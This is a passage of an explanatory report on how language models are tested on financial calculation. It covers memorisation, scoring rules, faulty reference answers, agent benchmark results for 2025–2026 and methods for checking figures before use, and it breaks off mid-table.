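There is good evidence that models memorise financial data. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that GPT-4o could give the exact level of the S&P 500 index on some past dates. Removing names doesn't reliably prevent recall. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the right quarter and year, from an earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It also recognised every anonymised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), models correctly answered 85% of questions about market prices from 2022 and 2023.

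This is a serious problem for tests of prediction. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* that GPT-4, given anonymous statements, forecast companies' earnings better than the median analyst. But if the model had already seen what happened next, it could have forecast well from memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 98.0% of the time for quarters after 2010 that its training data covered, but 40% of the time for quarters after that data ended.

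Lopez-Lira and colleagues also cite an experiment by another team, in which altering companies' financial statements reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions to chance. That team suspected memorisation. But the result is ambiguous, because even a model that analysed the altered statements perfectly could have predicted badly, since they may be poor evidence of what the real company went on to do.

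Calculation is different because the supplied figures fully determine the answer. If a tester changes last year's revenue, the correct growth rate changes too, regardless of the company's actual growth. Lopez-Lira and colleagues regard extracting objective facts from a text as usually safe from the problem they describe.

*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) describes a direct test of whether memory interferes with calculation. The researchers took 99 questions about real companies, replaced every figure that determined an answer, and recalculated the answers. Six models gave the recalculated answer 99.7% of the time, and 99.5% of the time when the original values were also present as decoys.

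So models rarely replace a figure they are given with one from memory. But the researchers gave the models the relevant evidence rather than a whole filing. A model that can't find a figure in a 200-page document might still supply one from memory. A tester can check for this by deleting the figure from the document and seeing whether the model gives one anyway.

Replacement figures should be plausible and fit the rest of the statement. The researchers dropped a hundredth question because a random replacement had given a company liabilities of more than 60 times its assets, and the models repeatedly failed to respond. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot errors in financial statements, notes that an altered figure such as $534.66 million stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. If the new figure feeds into a total, the tester should also update the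 total, or the model may reasonably respond that the statement doesn't add up. Testers can avoid the memory problem entirely by using invented companies or filings published after a model's training data ends.

### Are the changes realistic?

Real income statements don't list their rows in random order or call revenue "burger", so a buyer could fairly object that failures under such conditions are weak evidence of how a model performs in ordinary use. The objection is strongest against tests that search for the worst possible order, since a real filing is very unlikely to have exactly that order by chance.

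Artificial changes are still useful for finding the causes of errors. Replacing the headers showed that a fine-tuned model relied on labels, which wasn't apparent from its score of 99.54%. That reliance would matter as soon as the model was given a report from a company that uses different terminology. But the 16-point fall doesn't predict how often the model will fail in use.

Many other changes do occur in practice. Some companies print the latest year in the left-hand column and others in the right-hand one, and reversing the columns lowered GPT-4o's score on TAT-QA by 18 points on a 100-point scale. PDF conversion can merge rows and shift columns, and colleagues word the same request differently.

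A tester can therefore choose changes that occur in the documents the tool will process, and report those results separately from the results for artificial changes. For a firm that feeds scanned reports into a model, a slipped column deserves far more weight than a shuffled table. A firm that uses structured data from vendors may never see a slipped column, but two of its vendors may well give different values for the same figure.

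## How answers are scored, and when the score is wrong

A test score depends on a rule for marking answers correct and on reference answers that people wrote. Either can be wrong, sometimes by enough to change which of two tools scores higher.

### Two measures of accuracy

*Execution accuracy* is based on the final numbers alone, and *program accuracy* on the calculations behind them.

Researchers differ on what counts as a matching program. For FinQA, Chen and colleagues replace the figures in both programs with symbols and accept any program that is mathematically equivalent to the reference. These two are equivalent, because both calculate (a + b) − (c + d):

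```
add(a, b), add(c, d), subtract(#0, #1)
add(d, c), add(a, b), subtract(#1, #0)
```

Cho and colleagues compare the two programs as text, so the second one would fail. Their program accuracy scores therefore can't be compared directly with those in the FinQA paper.

Execution accuracy tends to be too high, because a wrong calculation sometimes gives the right number. Program accuracy tends to be too low, because a question can have several correct calculations. For example, one model might take total debt from a line on the balance sheet, and another might add up the individual debts. Both calculations are correct, but even FinQA's more lenient check would reject one of them because they use different operands.

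The experts who answered a sample of FinQA questions averaged 91.16% on execution accuracy and 87.49% on program accuracy. Experts seldom reach the right number by luck, so most of that gap probably comes from correct calculations that differ from the reference. The gap was similar, about 3.5 points, for the Llama model that Cho and colleagues fine-tuned on FinQA, probably because the model had learned to write programs in FinQA's style. A general model writing in its own style would fail to match the reference program much more often.

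### A right answer from the wrong calculation

The FinQA question about non-vested shares shows how execution accuracy can mislead. It asks for the percentage change in the shares' total value from 2009 to 2010:

| | 2009 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 762 | 713 | −6.43% |
| Value per share | $42 | $42 | 0% |
| Total value | 32,004 | 29,946 | −6.43% |

The 2021 system left out the value per share and got the right answer only because that value didn't change. If the value per share had risen to $50 in 2010, the total would have been 35,650, a rise of 11.39%, but the system's answer would still have been −6.43%.

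Execution accuracy counts the system's answer as correct, while an exact comparison of the programs rejects it. The FinQA paper doesn't make clear whether its own check would catch the mistake. The check catches it only if it treats the 42 for 2009 and the 42 for 2010 as different operands. If it gives both the same symbol, that symbol cancels out and the two programs count as equivalent.

### How close is close enough

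Models round their answers, so most tests accept a number that is close to the reference. BizBench allows a difference of 1%. Tang and colleagues allow 0.2%, and *FinChain* allows 5%. Three mistakes from earlier examples show how much the choice matters:

| Mistake | Correct | Given | Difference | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip in a mortgage balance | $4,597 | $4,634 | 0.8% | fail | pass | pass |
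| Return on closing instead of average assets | 1.217% | 1.208% | 0.7% | fail | pass | pass |
| 365 days instead of the test's 360 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 1.4% | fail | fail | pass |

The second mistake is a wrong method that happened to give nearly the right answer, so a test with a 1% tolerance would mark it correct. The third is a difference of convention, which a tester may want to accept, but no single tolerance would accept it and also reject the second.

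The FinChain paper justifies its 5% tolerance by noting that auditors often treat deviations below 5% of a base figure, such as earnings, as too small to matter. But auditors apply that threshold to the effect on the accounts as a whole. A 5% error in a single step of a calculation can grow much larger if a later step takes the difference between two similar numbers.

Cho and colleagues compare answers by rounding instead of by percentage. Two numbers match if they have the same sign and agree when both are rounded to the number of decimal places in either one. In one of their generated questions, a company's return on equity is 97.6 divided by 1,167.7, or 0.08358, but the listed answer is 0.0835, which is truncated instead of rounded. Under this rule, a model that correctly rounded to 0.0836 would fail, while a model that answered 0.1, which is about 20% too high, would pass because 0.0835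 also rounds to 0.1.

### Percentages, units and signs

A fall of 6.43% can appear as −6.43, −0.0643 or, if the question asks how much the value fell, 6.43. A strict scorer may reject two of these. A lenient scorer that treats 0.45 and 45 as the same answer will also accept a model's answer of 45% when the correct growth is 0.45%.

Lenient scoring can also hide errors in units and signs. Cho and colleagues strip out markers such as "million" and "k" before comparing answers, so $5 million and $5k become the same number. The original scoring of FinanceMath, a set of exam-style finance problems, ignored units and signs. Under that rule, the Garmin program with its two years swapped would count as correct.

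Reference answers can also mix up percentages and decimals. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) audited the 150 publicly available FinanceBench questions. The release stores the reference answers in two places, and the audit could compare them as numbers for 51 questions. On 15 of these, all about percentages, the two versions differed by a factor of exactly 100. For one question, the main data file had 1.9% and the files of model results had 0.019.

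That pair fits a question about Activision Blizzard's capital expenditure as a share of revenue, averaged over three years. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes the question and the company's statements:

- **2017:** 155 ÷ 7,017 = 2.21%
- **2018:** 131 ÷ 7,500 = 1.75%
- **2019:** 116 ÷ 6,489 = 1.79%

The average is 1.9%, and the question asks for an answer "in units of percents", so the main file is right. A tester who scored automatically against the other files would mark a correct answer wrong unless the scorer converted the units.

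Tesseract Academy also found that FinanceBench numbers its evidence pages from zero. All 187 evidence pages it could locate were one page later in the PDF than their listed numbers suggest. A test that checks a tool's page citations against these numbers without adding one would therefore mark every correct citation wrong.

### Scoring each step

A test can also score the intermediate steps. FinChain generates its questions from 290 templates covering 58 financial topics. Each template includes Python code that calculates every intermediate result as well as the answer, so the test has a correct value to compare with each step. The simplest questions average two steps and the hardest about four.

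The scoring method, ChainEval, works as follows:

1. Software compares the wording of each step in the model's answer with each reference step, and gives a similarity between 0 and 1.
2. If the two steps' results differ by more than 5%, the similarity becomes zero.
3. An alignment procedure pairs up the steps in order, allowing for extra or missing ones, and turns the pairings into a score for the whole solution.
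4. The final score is 90% step score and 10% whether the last answer is correct.

The researchers chose the 90/10 split because it agreed best with financial experts' ratings. They checked the method on 100 responses, from five models answering 20 questions each.

ChainEval can penalise a correct solution for being short. Suppose the reference solution first calculates gross profit as 800 − 600 = 200, and then the margin as 200 ÷ 800 = 25%. A model writes only "1 − 600 ÷ 800 = 25%". This single step is compared with both reference steps. It scores zero against the first, because 25% isn't 200, and perhaps 0.8 against the second. If the step score is the average of these, it is 0.4, and the final score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 46%.

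The published results show the same problem. The last column below removes the 10% for the final answer, leaving only the step score:

| Model | Final answer correct | ChainEval | Steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.3% | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5 | 82.0% | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.3% | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3% | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.7% | 65.3 | 63.2 |
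| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.2% | 65.2 | 63.1 |
| Fin-R1 (7B, finance) | 52.8% | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0% | 51.2 | 53.7 |

Newer models have since replaced all the leading models tested here. GPT-5 got two and a half times as many answers right as Llama 3.1 8B, but its step score was only about nine points higher. Among the first six models, those with higher step scores mostly got slightly fewer answers right. Much of the shortfall in a ChainEval score of 66 probably comes from correct steps that the model worded or divided differently, so the score doesn't mean that a third of the steps were wrong.

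DeepSeek-R1's low score on FinChain is probably a scoring failure as well. The model got 83.2% of Tang and colleagues' hard problems right with an allowed error of 0.2%, so it is unlikely to have got only 29% of FinChain's shorter problems right with an allowed error of 5%. More likely, the scoring software couldn't find the answers in the model's output.

Step scores still help locate errors. If gross profit is right and the margin is wrong, the mistake is in the last step. A tester can get most of that benefit by checking a few named intermediate results, without comparing the wording of the steps.

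### Grading by another model

Written answers are awkward for software to score, so researchers often have a second language model decide whether an answer matches the reference. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters More Than Scale*, show how far this can depart from a numerical check. They gave Llama 3.1 8B financial documents in four different ways and scored the same answers with a numerical rule and with a *judge*, which was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B. These are the percentages correct:

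| What the model received | FinQA, rule | FinQA, judge | ConvFinQA, rule | ConvFinQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 37.8 | 58.3 | 48.5 | 52.1 |
| Passages found by search | 31.1 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 57.5 |
| Single figures with labels | 42.3 | 56.5 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| The document plus stored notes | 29.3 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 63.8 |

On ConvFinQA, the judge gave its highest score to the system that ranked last under the rule. That system stored earlier questions and answers as notes. Of its 1,490 answers, the judge accepted 314 that the rule rejected. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system's answers sounded plausible but used the wrong measure or the wrong base for a percentage.

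The rule also makes mistakes, because it takes the last number in the answer. From "the margin reached 12.5% in 2021", it would take 2021. On FinQA, 58% of the answers from the model given the whole document contained more than one number. Some answers that only the judge accepted must have been right, and the true scores probably lie between the two columns. The judge was also a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

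Tang and colleagues used a safer method to score answers written out in steps. GPT-4o-mini extracted the final number, and a program compared it with the reference. GPT-4o-mini could still extract the wrong number, but it did not judge whether, for example, 12.5 was close enough to 15.2.

### Errors in the reference answers

One example in the FinQA paper has a doubtful reference answer. The question is about the net change in tax positions in 2014 at the utility company American Water. The table shows an increase of 53,818 and a decrease of 36,528, so the net change is 17,290, which matches the difference between the opening and closing balances. The reference program then adds 157, for a total of 17,447.

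The 157 is the interest and penalties outstanding at the end of 2014, which the table leaves out. It is a balance at a date, so it doesn't belong in a change over the year. If the question was meant to include interest and penalties, the program should have added the change in them, from 242 to 157, which gives 17,205. Chen and colleagues present the case as an example of their system lacking financial knowledge, and the system's answer was also wrong. But a model that answered 17,290 would fail under a 0.2% tolerance and pass under a 1% tolerance.

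The Garmin reference answer is also financially unsound, because it values the vested shares as if the company had granted them that year. An answer that used earlier years' values, or stated that the page doesn't give enough information, would be closer to good practice but would score zero.

Tang and colleagues measured how common such problems are. They had graduate students and two holders of the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification review 1,330 questions from four public sets. The reviewers corrected 95 answers (7.1%) and reworded another 113 questions that were unclear or impossible to answer. The team then retested two DeepSeek models on the revised questions with stricter scoring. The table leaves out the fourth set, which has only 47 questions:

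| Set | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions reworded | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 60.9% → 87.4% | 61.8% → 85.4% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 89.6% → 93.8% | 89.2% → 91.7% |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 71.0% → 83.5% | 58.5% → 59.5% |

CodeFinQA is BizBench's Python version of FinQA. DeepSeek-R1's score on it rose by 26.5 points, but the reviewers had changed only 14.2% of the questions. Even if the model had gone from wrong to right on all of those, at least 12 points would remain unexplained. They probably come from the new scoring rules, which specify the unit, the sign, the number of decimal places and whether the answer should be a percentage. In that case, a large share of the answers previously marked wrong were correct numbers in the wrong format.

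On FinanceMath, the revision widened DeepSeek-R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 from 12.5 points to 24, so the faulty questions had masked much of the difference between the models. But the reviewers had help from language models, and some of their corrections may favour a model's reading of a question.

Reports of errors in test questions can exaggerate the problem. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinMMDocR*, report revising 494 of 600 draft questions before releasing a test on long financial documents. Two language models had helped to prepare the drafts. Reviewers changed the pages listed as evidence in 451 cases, the solution in 80 (13% of the 600) and the wording of the question in 36. Some questions needed more than one change.

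Four worked examples in the published paper's appendix show the wrong answer because the paper swaps two pairs of answers. For instance, it gives 32.18 as the answer to a question about income tax, but the program for that question returns 2,395, which the paper prints under a question about inventory. The dataset itself may have the right answers.

### What it means to beat the human score

The human score on FinQA comes from two finance professionals, who matched the reference answers 92.25% and 90.06% of the time. With a sample of 200 questions, the average of 91.16% could easily be off by four points. Chen and colleagues paid them $2 a question, which covers about three and a half minutes at the $35 an hour that the question writers averaged, so the score reflects quick work rather than the best an expert can do.

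The two professionals also agreed with each other on 92.65% of questions, which makes it possible to estimate how often the reference was wrong. Their miss rates, 7.75% and 9.94%, add up to 17.69 percentage points. Questions that only one of them missed account for at most 7.35 of those points, because the two disagreed on every such question and on only 7.35% of questions overall. At least 10.34 points therefore come from questions both missed. Each of these counts twice in the total, so both missed at least 5.2% of questions. They may have given different answers from each other on some of these, so they agreed with each other but not with the reference on between 2.6% and 5.2% of questions.

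This calculation assumes that all the percentages cover the same questions, and two experts can make the same mistake. But the result is not far below the 6.9% of CodeFinQA answers that Tang and colleagues corrected.

If 7% of the reference answers are wrong, a tool that is right 98% of the time will score about 91% (0.98 × 0.93), the same as the professionals. A tool that scores 94% has matched the reference more often than two people working quickly on single pages. That is good evidence it can handle short calculations, but it doesn't show that it is better than an analyst who has the whole filing and time to check.

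A score of 97% would be suspicious, because a tool that was always right would get only 93%. The other four points would have to come from repeating the reference's mistakes. A model could do that by memorising the test answers, which have been public since 2021, or by learning the habits of the people who wrote them. In Cho and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on FinQA raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, from 35.90% to 75.26%, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that lead arose because the small model could write a program, while the larger models had to answer without showing any working. But the small model was also trained on thousands of reference programs by the same group of writers, and it probably learned their conventions as well as the finance.

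## How current systems perform on whole filings and analyst tasks

FinQA questions come with the right page attached, but an analyst usually starts with only a question and a company's name, and has to find and search the filings, do the calculation and write up the result. The best AI agents of late 2026 earn about 69% of the available credit on a hard test of such work. They are much better at questions about one or two filings than at valuing companies.

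### What an agent has to work with

The test, Finance Agent, comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. Its early versions had 537 questions, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026). The agent could search the web and EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings. A third tool downloaded documents and split them into pieces, and a fourth answered the agent's questions about the stored text, so the agent didn't have to read a whole annual report at once.

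One question was how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. The work has four steps:

1. Search EDGAR for Netflix and choose the annual reports for 2023 and 2024.
2. Download and store both reports.
3. In each report, find the table of the company's purchases of its own shares.
4. Add up the three months in each quarter and calculate the percentage change.

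| Shares bought back | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| October | 287,360 | 519,883 |
| November | 2,708,477 | 457,732 |
| December | 2,481,771 | 188,212 |
| **Quarter** | **5,477,608** | **1,165,827** |

The number fell by 78.7%, which matches the expert's answer of 79%. The arithmetic is simple, but the question would not fit into FinQA. It needs two filings, and adding the months two at a time takes a six-step program, one step more than FinQA allows. Agents in these versions had no calculator, so they had to do the sums in text.

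Vals AI's published sample answer has the right number but a misleading explanation. It attributes the fall in shares repurchased largely to Netflix's higher share price. Multiplying the monthly average prices in the answer by the shares bought shows that Netflix spent $2.50 billion in the 2023 quarter and only $0.91 billion in the 2024 quarter. If spending had stayed the same, higher prices would have reduced the number of shares by about 42%, so the 64% cut in spending was the bigger cause. A test that scores only the final number would miss this mistake, and an analyst might copy it into a report.

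Some models fail because they can't operate the tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 did well on FinChain, where each question includes the necessary figures. On version 1.1 of Finance Agent, it scored 2.35% with its reasoning mode on and zero with it off. It probably failed at searching or submitting its answers, since it could do financial calculations.

### Partial credit and perfect answers

OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on the first version of the test in 2025, the best of 22 models, at an average cost of $3.69 a question, The Decoder reported. Version 2 came out on 12 May 2026, according to Vals AI's *News* (2026). It has 927 questions, most of them harder than before, and Vals AI keeps 450 of them secret for the official scores. Agents also get a calculator and a tool for looking up share prices.

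Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) explains the new scoring, in which a jury of three language models marks each answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks are *dealbreakers*, essential facts or figures without which an answer scores zero. Otherwise, the answer earns *partial credit* according to the weights of the checks it passes. The stricter *all-pass* score counts only answers that pass every check.

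One question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to its customers for 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The sample answer calculated that share correctly, at 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025, and said that Centene had been closer to owing a rebate in 2020. But it said that some of Centene's local plans had owed rebates in both years, while the checks required a statement that the company owed none. The answer received 60% of the credit, but its all-pass score would be zero.

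The deduction may be unfair. According to the answer, insurers calculate these rebates separately for each state and plan, and a Centene subsidiary paid $87.5 million to customers in Missouri in 2025. Vals AI designs its questions to have a single unambiguous answer, but "owed a rebate" can refer to the whole company or to any of its plans.

Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 on 29 October 2026, with 65.40% under partial credit and 55.79% under all-pass. The 44% of its answers that failed at least one check added only 9.6 points to its partial-credit score, so they earned about 22% of the available credit on average. Many of them probably missed a dealbreaker and received no credit. By the test's standard, then, most of Argon's failures were more serious than leaving out a detail.

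### Scores from different versions

Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* gives these results for 19 November 2026, among others:

| Model | Score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3 min |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 min |
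| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.66% | $4.32 | 13 min |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 5 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 38 min |

The order of the top five is uncertain. If version 2.1 has about as many test questions as version 2, each score could easily be off by four points. The differences in cost are much clearer. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, came within two points of the leader for less than a twentieth of the price.

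It is tempting to draw a line from 48.3% in 2025 to 69.47% in November 2026, but the test changed along the way. Models that took more than one version show how much this matters:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% | 51.51% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58.59% | 67.85% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 65.40% | 67.66% |

Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by almost 13 points when version 2 introduced harder questions, tighter limits on rounding and the dealbreaker rule. Between version 2 and version 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 gained more than nine points while Gemini 4 Argon gained only two, which erased Argon's lead of almost seven points over Opus 5.5. Because the gains were so uneven, no single adjustment could convert scores from one of these versions to the other.

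Even the first version and version 1.1 are not directly comparable, because for version 1.1 Vals AI had finance experts check the questions, replaced vague dates such as "current year" with exact ones, and changed the search tool and the grading model.

Progress is easier to see within version 2. These are the best scores at four points in 2026:

| Date | Partial credit | All-pass |
|---|---|---|
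| May, around the release | about 52% | under 40% |
| 9 June | 57.86% | about 46% |
| 19 August | 60.60% | 50.88% |
| 29 October | 65.40% | 55.79% |

The August figures come from AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026). The best partial-credit score rose by about 13 points in less than six months. The best score on version 2 in October was only one point higher than the best score on version 1.1, which was 64.37% in June.

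AllMind, itself a software vendor, also warns against treating these scores as evidence about commercial research products. Vals AI gives every model the same basic tools, but a product built on one of these models may have better or worse data and search.

### Building a model in Excel

Financial models in Excel involve longer calculations. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) covers tasks such as valuing a company from its forecast cash flows or modelling a *leveraged buyout*, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money. Each task would take an expert at least five hours. Most tasks include the necessary data, so finding figures matters less than in Finance Agent.

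Agents do every task both by filling in a template and by starting from scratch. The template score is the share of cells whose values match the expert's workbook. For work done from scratch, a language model checks the numbers, formulas and presentation. Microsoft Excel recalculates every workbook before grading.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score on 20 October 2026, 76.67%, at $15.93 and about half an hour per task. In the workbooks it built from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 87% and 61%, so the gap between formulas and numbers has barely narrowed.

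Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right input cells, even when those cells contain the wrong values. If an agent enters revenue growth of 5% when the task specifies 4%, every formula may be right, but the valuation and the forecasts of revenue, profit and cash flow will be wrong.

Wrong formulas alone could also produce a gap of this size. If each formula is right 89% of the time, independently of the others, a number that depends on four of them is right 0.89⁴ = 63% of the time. Some number checks may also fail because the agent made a reasonable assumption that differs from the expert's. To separate input errors from these other two causes, a reviewer can correct the inputs and let Excel recalculate. Any numbers that are still wrong must come from the formulas or a difference in method.

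The percentages for each kind of check may also be too high. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 69% of number checks, more than any other model, 87% of formula checks and 81% of presentation checks. But its overall score for building from scratch was 53.5%, lower than any of those three rates. The most likely explanation is that it sometimes produced no usable workbook and the breakdown leaves those attempts out.

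Vals AI describes a high score as a sign of "substantial but incomplete work". It has moved this benchmark to a new version with a different grading model, so later scores will need to be compared separately.

### What is largely solved and what isn't

Models can now reliably find a named figure in an ordinary US financial statement and do simple arithmetic with it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rarely misinterpreted such figures in NumTrace. Vals AI dropped its easy retrieval categories from version 2 of Finance Agent.

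The harder categories that replaced them show where models still struggle. These were the best scores in each group on 9 June 2026:

| Category | What it involves | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis, general questions | Comparing results with forecasts, calculating growth and ratios, summarising filings | over 70% |
| Disclosure and market analysis | Tracking changes in how a company reports, explaining share price moves | about 65% |
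| Adjustments and comparables | Reconciling different profit measures, valuing similar companies on the same basis | 45–50% |
| Financial modelling and precedents | Forecasting and valuing companies, working out the multiples paid in past takeovers | up to 23% |

The leading overall score has risen since June, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. But valuation was still the models' weak point on the Excel benchmark in October. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data and 70% on both buyouts and cash flow valuations. Vals AI attributes the difference to errors carrying through the long chain of linked calculations in a valuation, whereas a mistake in a summary usually doesn't affect other figures.

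The lower categories also depend more on conventions that the question doesn't state. For example, when comparing takeovers of oil companies, analysts may add exploration costs back to EBITDA because companies account for these costs differently. A model that skips this step can find every figure correctly and still get the wrong multiple. Similarly, scores in FinIndices fell sharply when the prompt did not include the formula.

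Smaller models also lose accuracy over long calculations. Vals AI compared two models on a valuation based on forecast cash flows. Claude Opus 4.7 found the inputs, ran many calculations at once and finished in 12 turns, passing most of the checks. GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, 27 of them for single calculator operations. It failed most of the checks because its results were close but outside the permitted margin.

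Long credit agreements also remain difficult for models. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) tested models on these documents until August 2026, when Vals AI retired it because scores had levelled off. The highest score was 73.19%, from Claude Opus 5. Faulty reference answers may explain part of the shortfall, but a plateau at that level doesn't show that models have mastered these agreements.

It is also unclear how these scores compare with a person's. Vals AI wrote the version 2 questions for an investment banking analyst in their second or third year, but that is the intended difficulty, not a measure of how analysts scored. A junior analyst might score above or below 69%. Experts also make mistakes on long tasks, as they did on FinHopper's six-step questions.

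## Catching wrong answers before they are used

Someone using a language model at work has no reference answer, but they can check where the figures came from, whether they are consistent with each other, and whether a second calculation gives the same result. Each check catches only some errors.

### Tracing figures to the page

The simplest check is to look up each number used in the calculation in the filing, which exposes invented and miscopied figures. This works far better when the tool has to cite the page or cell each number came from.

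Tesseract Academy tried a version of this check on 1,617 numerical answers that older models had given to FinanceBench questions. People had already marked 68.8% of them correct. A program flagged 638 answers because their figure did not appear on the question's evidence page. Of these, 290 were wrong and 348 were right. Of the remaining 60.5% of answers, 78.0% were correct. When the program searched the whole filing instead, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 57.4% to 3.6%. A typical filing in the set contains 1,270 different numbers, so a wrong figure nearly always appears in it somewhere.

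A real tool would probably gain less, because the benchmark supplied the page that held the evidence. The program also searched for the final answer. This penalises correct calculations, because a ratio such as inventory turnover may not appear in the filing. Tracing the operands to the filing avoids that problem.

A figure that can be traced to a company's report can still be the wrong one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models Zhu and colleagues tested, gave 7,832 as the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026. That number is in Microsoft's first-quarter report, but the year-end figure was 9,227.

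### Periods, units and accounting identities

To catch the Microsoft error, a checker has to record the period, unit and company for each operand and compare them with the question. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, describe software that does this. They also had a language model sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 |
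| Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 |
| Mismatched companies, units or measures | 8 |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting identity | 2 |

No person checked the sorting, so the counts are rough. But they suggest that rerunning the arithmetic would catch very few of these errors.

An *accounting identity* is a relationship that must hold between figures, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. If a model's figures break an identity, at least one of them is wrong or something is missing. If they satisfy it, they may still come from the wrong column. Apple's income statement, which Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use as an example, shows why (in millions of dollars):

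| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 416,161 | 391,035 |
| Cost of sales | 220,960 | 210,352 |
| Gross profit | 195,201 | 180,683 |

Checking that revenue minus cost of sales equals gross profit would not catch a model that used the 2024 column for a question about 2025, because the equation holds in both years. It also would not catch a model that misread every figure as being in thousands.

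Identities also leave many figures unchecked. In *FinVerBench*, a program tested 15 relationships in the statements of 43 large US companies. It raised no false alarms and caught 52.8% of the planted errors. It found every mismatch between two statements, such as different net income figures on the income and cash flow statements, but only 14.2% of errors in comparisons between years. With 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the added tests failed because the simplified statements were missing line items.

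### Recomputing by a second route

A checker can also calculate the same result from different figures. Apple's operating expenses for 2025 are research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs, or 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. They are also gross profit minus operating income, or 195,201 − 133,050 = 62,151. A misread figure in either calculation would almost certainly make the results differ. But if the model took all four figures from the wrong year, the results would match and both would be wrong.

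VeriFin automates this kind of check using XBRL, a system of machine-readable tags that US companies attach to the figures in their filings. The tags identify the measure, period and unit, and many also show which items add up to a total. The software works out the figures and formula without relying on the model's answer, and gives no verdict if it can't establish both. On 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, it accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

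These questions suited the method because Hall and colleagues built them from the same tagged relationships that the software can use for checking. A company-defined measure, such as adjusted EBITDA, may have no tagged formula to check against.

### When repeated runs agree on the wrong figure

Asking the same question several times helps with random slips, but not when the model misreads the filing the same way every time. If each run independently has a 20% chance of a slip, at least three of five runs will be right 94% of the time.

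Suppose a company reports cumulative revenue and operating profit, and a user asks for the operating margin in the third quarter. These are invented figures, in millions:

| | First half (reported) | Nine months (reported) | Third quarter (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 240 | 360 | 120 |
| Operating profit | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Margin | 12.5% | 10% | 5% |

A model that overlooks the word "cumulative" divides 36 by 360 and answers 10%, twice the true margin. It may well make this mistake in all five runs. Both figures come from the right rows, have the same unit and cover the same period, and the division is correct. To catch the mistake, a checker has to compare the period the figures cover (nine months) with the period in the question (three months).

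Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. In *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026), five runs agreed on 210 of 250 financial questions. Of those answers, 92.4% were correct and the other 16 were wrong.

Stronger models may still repeat the same wrong answer across runs. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that a model made fewer errors when allowed to reason at length, but the remaining errors were more alike from run to run. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which tested small models on hard science questions, agreement among a few runs didn't reliably show where voting would help. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is still a good reason to investigate it.

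### Answering fewer questions more accurately

A tool can respond to a failed check by abstaining, which means declining to give a number. Its *coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and its *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct. Stricter checks usually raise accuracy and lower coverage. For example, three settings of the same tool might give these results on 100 questions:

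| Setting | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
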